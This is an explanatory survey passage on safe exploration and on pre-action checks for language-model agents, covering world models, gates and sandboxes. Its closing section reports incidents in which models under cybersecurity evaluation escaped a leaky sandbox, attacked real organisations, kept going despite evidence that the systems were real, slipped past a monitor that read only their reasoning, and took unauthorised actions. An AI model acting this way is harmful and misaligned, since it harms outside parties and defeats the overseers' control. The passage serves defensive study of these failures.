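A budget for lost reward does not protect against a single disaster. If one trial overheats the machines, nine earlier hours of good performance do not undo the damage. A limit on expected cost does not protect against a disaster either, especially when an action's results vary widely.

Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, therefore limit the cost that actually occurs in each round. In their main example, a doctor chooses a dose, and a larger dose increases both the average side effect and its variability. If *g* is the strength of the dose between 0 and 1, *c* the average side effect at full strength, *k* a bound on its random variation and τ the safety limit, the dose must satisfy

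*g* × (*c* + *k*√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ.

The side effect then stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm starts with small doses and uses pessimistic estimates of *c* until it has more data.

Suppose *c* = 4, *k* = 1 and τ = 5. A limit on the expected side effect would allow the full dose. If the variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of patients would then exceed the limit. With δ = 0.01, the formula allows only 71% of the full dose, and about 0.1% of patients would exceed the limit. In experiments, this approach produced substantially fewer violations than methods that limit only the expected value. The drawback is that many patients receive a lower dose than they would have tolerated. The permitted risk also applies to every round, so 1,000 rounds at δ = 0.01 could still include ten violations.

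### When actions affect later states

In a bandit problem, the default works equally well after any trial. In most real systems, a trial changes the state, and the default may then do worse than usual. Suppose a trial empties a tank of chilled water in the machine hall. The default fan setting will use extra energy until the tank is full again, so returning to it does not immediately rebuild the budget.

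*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extends the constraint to such systems. The expected total reward of the policies run so far must be at least (1 − *f*) times what the default would have earned if it had run from the start. The algorithm keeps a set of models that fit the data. It picks the best policy under the most favourable model, then estimates that policy's reward under the least favourable one. If the constraint would still hold with this pessimistic estimate, the policy runs for a while. Otherwise, the default runs. Data from the default still improve the models, whereas OnSlicing discarded such data.

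Total regret over *T* steps grows in proportion to √*T*, as it does without the constraint. But the number of steps on the default may also grow with √*T*, while in the bandit problem it grows only logarithmically. If the system resets after each run, the number of runs on the default again grows only logarithmically.

In a simulated stock-control problem, the default policy earned an average of 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. The new algorithm met the constraint throughout the first 15,000 steps at every level of caution tested, while the unconstrained version often broke it. But the new algorithm followed the default policy at first and learned more slowly, especially when the permitted loss was small.

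The proof assumes that, under every policy, the system can eventually get from any state to any other. This is reasonable for a warehouse, which can order more stock when it runs out. The guarantee does not cover experiments that could destroy equipment, because a burnt-out machine does not recover.

### Training against many simulators

When several models fit the records, engineers can train a policy to work in all of them. Domain randomisation does this by changing the simulator's settings during training, for example the strength of a motor or the slipperiness of a floor. Tangri and Calliess describe SPiDR as a more cautious version. It adds a penalty to the safety cost wherever the simulators disagree, so the policy learns to avoid situations that the engineers do not understand well. With an average cost *c̄* across the simulators, a disagreement *D* and a penalty weight λ, the training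 cost is roughly

*c̄* + λ*D*.

The same idea applies to temperature in the machine hall, here using twins A and B and a weight of 1 on their disagreement. At an airflow of 6.5, the twins predict 25.7 and 24.1 °C. The average is 24.9 °C and the disagreement is 1.6 °C, so the penalised prediction is 26.5 °C, which is within the 27 °C limit. At an airflow of 6, the penalised prediction is 27.3 °C, so the policy would avoid that airflow even though both twins predict temperatures within the limit.

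The protection depends on which simulators the engineer includes. Suppose the real hall follows

temperature = 15 + 80/*v*,

which also gives 23 °C at the old airflow of 10. At 6.5, the air would reach 27.3 °C and overheat the machines. Neither A nor B describes this hall, so the penalty for their disagreement is too small.

SPiDR's safety guarantee therefore covers only systems within the assumed set. In Tangri and Calliess's experiments, SPiDR varied only the motor strength on the two robot tasks, but the "real" robots also differed in mass and damping, and the robot in the hazard task responded one step late. SPiDR stayed safe on both tasks, although its guarantee did not cover these robots.

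The penalty weight also needed tuning. If it is too large, the cost limit becomes impossible to meet, and training then reduces the penalised cost without improving the reward. Tangri and Calliess tried several values on three versions of each "real" system and kept one that gave few unsafe policies and a high reward. On an actual plant, those trials could cause the accidents the method is supposed to prevent.

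### Combining the methods

SPiDR can train a cautious candidate, and Dejavu can then test it on real data. In the machine hall, the engineer could first widen the safe range with small trials on mild days, then let the incumbent vary the fan speed at random within it. Those runs would provide data for testing candidates, although the hall would still have to meet Dejavu's other assumptions. The conservative algorithms could limit the energy wasted during the trials, while a separate thermostat guards against overheating.

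| Approach | Main assumptions | Guarantee | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify from the incumbent's runs (Dejavu) | Separate runs, a stable system, and an incumbent that sometimes takes the candidate's actions | A limit on the probability of ever running a policy whose expected cost is too high | Months or years of data, safe candidates with little slack, and all entirely new actions |
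| Widen a safe region (Causal Online Learning) | Known causes, a stable system, and similar effects from similar settings | The estimated region is safe with a chosen probability | Some unsafe trials and the work of drawing the causal graph |
| Let the default pay (Conservative UCB) | A stable default that works equally well after any trial | Total expected reward probably never falls more than a chosen fraction below the default's | Slower learning, with no protection against a single disaster |
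| Let the default pay when actions affect later states | The system can recover from every state | The same, for the policies run so far | More time on the default and no cover for irreversible harm |
| Train against many simulators (SPiDR) | The real system lies within the assumed set | The training method limits expected cost for systems in that set | Reward wherever the simulators disagree, and any trials needed for tuning |

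## Simulated checks for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads a task, picks an action such as a click, a command or a message, reads the result and picks the next action. These agents now use websites, files and software tools, and no twin covers everything they can affect. A few numbers describe the machine hall, but the result of one click on a website may depend on a database the agent cannot observe, another company's software and what other users are doing.

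Many of these actions are also hard to undo. If the hall's fans run slightly too slowly, speeding them up can cool the air again, but an agent cannot unsend an email or restore a deleted file that has no backup. Most agents in this section adapt only by reading the record of earlier steps, while the language model stays fixed. The experiments therefore provide more evidence about how well a check works than about how it affects learning.

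### Running a copy or predicting the result

One way to check an action is to run it first in an executable copy of the system it would affect. The copy can be a sandbox, which is a closed-off computer, or a staging system, which is a copy of a service where developers test changes before release. If an agent proposes a command that deletes old invoices, the operator can copy the folder, run the command on the copy and check which files are gone. This reveals effects inside the copy that nobody thought to look for, but not effects outside it. A copy of a shop's software can show that it recorded an order, but not whether the bank will charge the customer twice. Operators can rarely copy other companies' websites, and a copy of the invoice folder goes out of date as soon as new invoices arrive.

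The alternative is to predict the result. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, define a text world model as a function *M* that takes the current state *s* and a proposed action *a* and returns a text description of the next state:

predicted next state = *M*(*s*, *a*).

*M* can be ordinary code, often written by a language model. Code gives the same answer every time and people can inspect it, but someone has to write it for each environment, and the environment's rules must be clear enough to put into code. *M* can also be a language model. Like the video simulators for robots, it can cover situations that nobody has equations for, but it may produce made-up details.

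Li and colleagues report that trained models predict a single step with about 99% accuracy in structured text environments, such as a simulated household. But a high average can hide errors that matter to the task. For example, a prediction may match nearly every word of the next web page and still leave out the product that the agent was told to buy.

### The predictive check, step by step

Suppose an agent has to free space on a shared drive.

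1. The agent proposes one or more actions, such as deleting a folder, compressing it or moving it to an archive.
2. For each action, the world model predicts what the drive would contain afterwards. It can continue for several steps by choosing a likely next action and predicting that result too.
3. A scoring program, often the same language model, rates each predicted outcome against the task and any safety rules.
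4. The check uses the ratings to decide what happens.
5. If an action runs, the agent reads the real result and starts again.

The decision in step 4 can take three forms. The check can rank the candidates and run the best one, but if all three candidates would destroy files that somebody needs, one of them still runs. It can accept or refuse each action against a pass mark. This can stop all three candidates, but then the drive stays full. Or it can send a refused action back with a reason, for example that two files in the folder changed yesterday, so that the agent can leave those files out. If the prediction is wrong, the agent then works around a problem that doesn't exist. Each new attempt also gives a dangerous action another chance to pass by mistake.

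Most published experiments test ranking, and they count completed tasks instead of accidents.

### Predictions and other gates

A check that accepts or refuses actions must at least predict whether an action will work. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested how well three language models do this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Some actions were impossible, such as taking an object from a place the agent had already left. The smallest model, Llama-8B, predicted that 86% of these actions would work. The larger models, Qwen-27B and Gemma-31B, predicted success for 25% and 27% of them.

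When the researchers told the models to consider an action's preconditions first, the figures fell to 32%, 11% and 3%. But Llama-8B also predicted failure for a quarter of the actions that would have worked. An impossible action in ALFWorld does no harm, so these figures measure wrong predictions, not accidents.

A gate can also check actions without simulating them. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns a reusable procedure for a recurring computer task, such as filing expenses. Before each action that changes something, a model uses the current screen to estimate whether the action should run now. The gate blocks the action if the probability of "no" is at least 0.78. To test the gate, the researchers started correct procedures from unexpected states, which produced 24 actions that the gate was supposed to block.

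| Model used as the gate | Correct runs with a wrong block | Bad actions that passed | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | at most 8.4% | 17 of 24 | 1.5 seconds |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.4–25.0% | 6 of 24 | 1.6 seconds |

With only 24 cases, the stricter gate's true rate of false acceptance could be from about 10% to 47%. Neither gate would be enough on its own for irreversible actions.

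Suh and colleagues also tested whole procedures by running them on freshly reset computers. Two judging programs checked each run for mistakes, and a coding model then revised the procedure. The judges rejected 69–94% of the unreliable final procedures but accepted only 11–40% of the reliable ones. These false rejections led to further revisions, which took time and money, but they did not permanently block a procedure, because the system used the latest version when its budget ran out.

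Learning a procedure takes resources up front, and the average procedure needed 3 to 27 later runs to save as much as learning it had used. On a benchmark of much longer tasks, though, the learned procedures solved only 16.8% of tasks in all three attempts, while an agent that planned every step afresh solved 22.4%.

### Prediction over several steps

*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested how far ahead language models can predict what will happen on a computer. Given a screen and an action, three models picked the true next screen from two options in 77–86% of 100 cases, where guessing would score 50%. When the models had to write a complete plan, only 50–65% of the plans matched the correct procedure. With a relevant tutorial to read, 85–95% matched. Part of that improvement is unsurprising because the researchers also took the correct procedures from tutorials.

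R-WoM uses the same idea while an agent works. It searches for tutorials, predicts several steps ahead for each candidate action and ranks the results. The table shows the share of tasks completed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, out of 87 desktop tasks and 113 web tasks for which tutorials were available.

| Method | Desktop tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction, no tutorials | 28.5% | 28.9% |
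| Tutorials only | 27.8% | 32.8% |
| Prediction only | 31.2% | 31.9% |
| Prediction with tutorials (R-WoM) | 38.5% | 34.6% |

On the desktop tasks, the agent needed both parts to improve much. On the web, tutorials alone gave about two thirds of the gain. Predicting further ahead helped up to two steps without tutorials and about three with them, after which success fell. A prediction that is reliable for three steps can catch a deletion that takes effect at once, but it would miss a changed setting that causes trouble a week later.

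### Leaving the decision to simulate to the agent

In January 2026, *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, by Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, reported experiments that offered agents a simulator as an optional tool. The experiments tested nine models that can read text and images on four interactive tasks, including pushing boxes to targets and moving objects with a robot arm. For these tasks the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were correct. The researchers compared agents that did not know about the simulator, agents that could choose to use it and agents that had to use it before acting.

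Access to a simulator did not reliably help the agents. Most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average in the interactive tasks when they could use one. Some agents used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and agents misused its predictions about 15% of the time. Requiring agents to simulate did not reliably help either. Qian and colleagues traced most of the problems to how the agents decided when to simulate, what a result meant and how to act on it.

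This gives operators a reason to put the check outside the agent. In the compulsory version of the experiment, the agent read the prediction but could still ignore it. A separate program can run the simulation and apply the pass mark without relying on the agent's judgement, though somebody still has to write a good pass mark.

### When a model checks its own proposals

Many agents use one language model both to propose actions and to predict their results. WebDreamer, an early agent of this kind, raised success on a set of web tasks from 26.0% to 37.0%. But the usual comparison is with an agent that has no predictions at all, so it cannot show whether the agent benefited from foresight or just from having more text about each action.

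In November 2026, Chen and Chen separated the two by changing only the note attached to each candidate action. They graded 1,590 single decisions against the best possible plan, then ran 134 complete games. The results below are for Qwen-27B.

| Note attached to each candidate | Best action chosen | Games completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 81.3% |
| The model's own prediction | 85.2% | 90.3% |
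| The real next observation | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| What the agent last saw at that place | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| What the action is meant to achieve | 86.4% | 86.6% |
| Predictions attached to the wrong candidates | 78.2% | 76.1% |

The model clearly used the notes, since true notes helped and misplaced ones hurt. Its own predictions made no difference to single decisions because they mostly repeated information it was already using.

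Over a complete game, the same predictions helped about as much as the truth (90.3% and 88.8% differ by two games). But when the agent followed a prediction that the object it needed was in a new place, the object was there only 32% of the time. Repeating an earlier observation gave two thirds of the gain. Chen and Chen conclude that the notes help mainly because the model no longer has to search a long history for information it already has about each action. The evidence for this is weaker for Gemma-31B, where repeating earlier observations added only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

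A model that checks its own proposals therefore provides little independent evidence that they are safe. Predictions from a different model can help if that model has more knowledge. Llama-8B chose the best action 5.0 percentage points more often with Qwen-27B's predictions, while its own predictions lowered the rate by 1.2 points. Gemma-31B, which already had about as much knowledge as Qwen-27B, gained nothing from Qwen-27B's predictions. These results come from a single text environment in which the agents looked one step ahead, and results on web tasks may differ.

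### Putting a price on declining

A check takes time and money, so the decision to run one should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that stored a customer's address 60 days ago. The agent might reasonably use the address for routine documents but should confirm it before shipping something valuable.

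Let *p* be the probability that the address is wrong, θ the loss from shipping to a wrong address and κ the cost of declining to ship. Without a check, the expected loss from shipping is *p*θ. Suppose a check costs *c* and gives the right answer with probability *r*. If it confirms the address, the probability of an error falls to

*p*(1 − *r*) / [(1 − *p*)*r* + *p*(1 − *r*)].

With *p* = 10%, *r* = 95%, *c* = $0.50 and κ = $5, the expected losses are as follows. In the middle column, the agent takes the cheaper option after seeing the result of the check.

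| Loss if the address is wrong | Ship now | Check first | Decline now |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | **$0.50** | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| $200 | $20.00 | **$2.20** | $5.00 |
| $2,000 | $200.00 | $5.50 | **$5.00** |

The agent would ship the $5 parcel regardless of the check's result, so the check is wasted. It would decline to ship the $2,000 parcel regardless of the result, because even a confirmed address has a 0.6% chance of being wrong, and the expected loss of about $11.60 is more than the $5 cost of declining. Checking first is the best choice for losses between about $13 and $760. A more reliable check would raise the upper limit. An operator can use the same calculation to decide whether a simulation is worth running, with *r* as the simulator's reliability for that kind of action.

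Wang and colleagues built a gate on this principle and tested it in ToolSandbox, a set of simulated software tools. The tests deliberately included outdated memories, and running every proposed action would have caused harm in 66.7% of cases. The gate approved all the safe actions and no harmful ones. It also spent 33.9% less on checks than a version that did not adapt to earlier results. Harm still occurred in 7.0% of all runs, because the gate checked the facts behind an action but not whether the agent had understood the request. In a second environment, AppWorld, a simpler version of the gate let harmful actions run in 7.9% of cases and allowed only 70.5% of the safe ones.

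The method also needs a number for how harmful each kind of mistake is. If nobody can say how harmful it is to leak a document or offend a customer, the gate will use whatever number its designer picked.

### What the agent does after a refusal

If a check finds that a fact is wrong, the gate designed by Wang and colleagues returns the action to the agent with the new evidence. The agent can then propose a different action, which must also pass the gate. In ToolSandbox, a third of the original proposals were safe and ran. In a further 11% of cases, the agent made a new plan and an approved action ran. In 32% of cases, the agent finished after the feedback without running any approved action. Stopping may be right if the facts have changed, but it can also leave the user's task unfinished.

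Suh and colleagues list other options: pass the task to a more flexible agent, learn the procedure again, or ask a person, which they suggest for fields such as healthcare and finance.

Doing nothing is a safe fallback only if the agent has not already changed something. If an agent cancels a customer's old booking and the new one then fails the check, the customer has no booking. The check should cover both steps before the agent takes the first, just as a check in the machine hall should confirm that the old fan setting can still cool the air.

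### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much more ambitious check with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification within that model, or calculates an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

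In the hall, the twin would be the world model and the 27 °C limit would be the specification. A verifier would have to cover every load and every kind of weather in the model, while a simulated check tries only some of them. The demands on the model are also high. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect reaches only level 1 on the paper's scale from 0 to 5, and a language model that predicts web pages is roughly that kind of simulator.

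The first argument for the proposal is that tests can find failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. A formal guarantee would also come with explicit assumptions, which regulators and the public could challenge.

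An obvious objection is that the world may be too complex for anyone to build an adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues make three replies. First, the model can include its own uncertainty. If it has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Like the other per-step guarantees, this one weakens quickly over long runs. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is only 37% if errors are independent.

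Their second reply is that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate models are possible. This may be true of the most extreme scenarios. But a neural network can predict well without giving people a model they can inspect, and an agent can cause ordinary harm while badly misjudging its situation.

Finally, the paper argues that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model just makes them explicit. This is an advantage, but an explicit assumption can still be false, so the paper also recommends watching for signs that the model is wrong and keeping a trusted backup system ready.

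Dalrymple also directed Safeguarded AI, a research programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme dropped a planned phase of machine-learning research because general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the needed abilities. The programme turned instead to a broader set of tools for mathematical proof, with a formally verified firewall as a leading candidate for a first demonstration. ARIA later also shifted its applications work from physical systems towards cybersecurity.

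The agency gave the pace of AI progress as its reason, not the difficulty of modelling the world. Still, the objection that the world is hard to model is weakest for software, which follows rules that people can write down exactly. Success with a firewall would be little evidence that anyone can model how customers react to an agent's emails.

### Sandboxes with a way out

A sandbox also depends on the assumption that nothing inside it can reach the real world. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases where this assumption was false. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests their hacking skills on fictional targets. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found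 three incidents in which a model had broken into the systems of real organisations. In one, harmful software that a model had published ran on 15 outside computers. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and said that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four.

A predictive model only produces text when given a dangerous proposal, but an executable copy runs the proposed action, which can cause real harm through any connection left open to outside systems. Labeling the copy a "simulation" can increase this risk, because it gives the agent a reason to try things it would otherwise avoid.

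Anthropic at first attributed the attacks mainly to the models' false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. When researchers replayed parts of the most serious incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. An operator therefore cannot rely on the agent to notice a broken sandbox.

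The operator also cannot rely on a monitor that reads only the agent's reasoning. One such monitor missed the most serious incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's first report recommends testing every possible internet connection before a run starts and watching the logs during it. Both checks can work without relying on anything the agent writes.

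Anthropic also rebuilt the most serious incident as a simulation. The original model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems. Unlike a fan, an agent may behave differently when it is being tested, so a sandbox can copy the software perfectly and still mispredict the agent.

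Isolation makes this problem harder, because a closed sandbox has to replace banks, websites and other people with stand-ins that an agent may recognise. Some testers accept the risk of a live connection to make the test more realistic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access in a separate test, and that the model also took unauthorised actions in that test.
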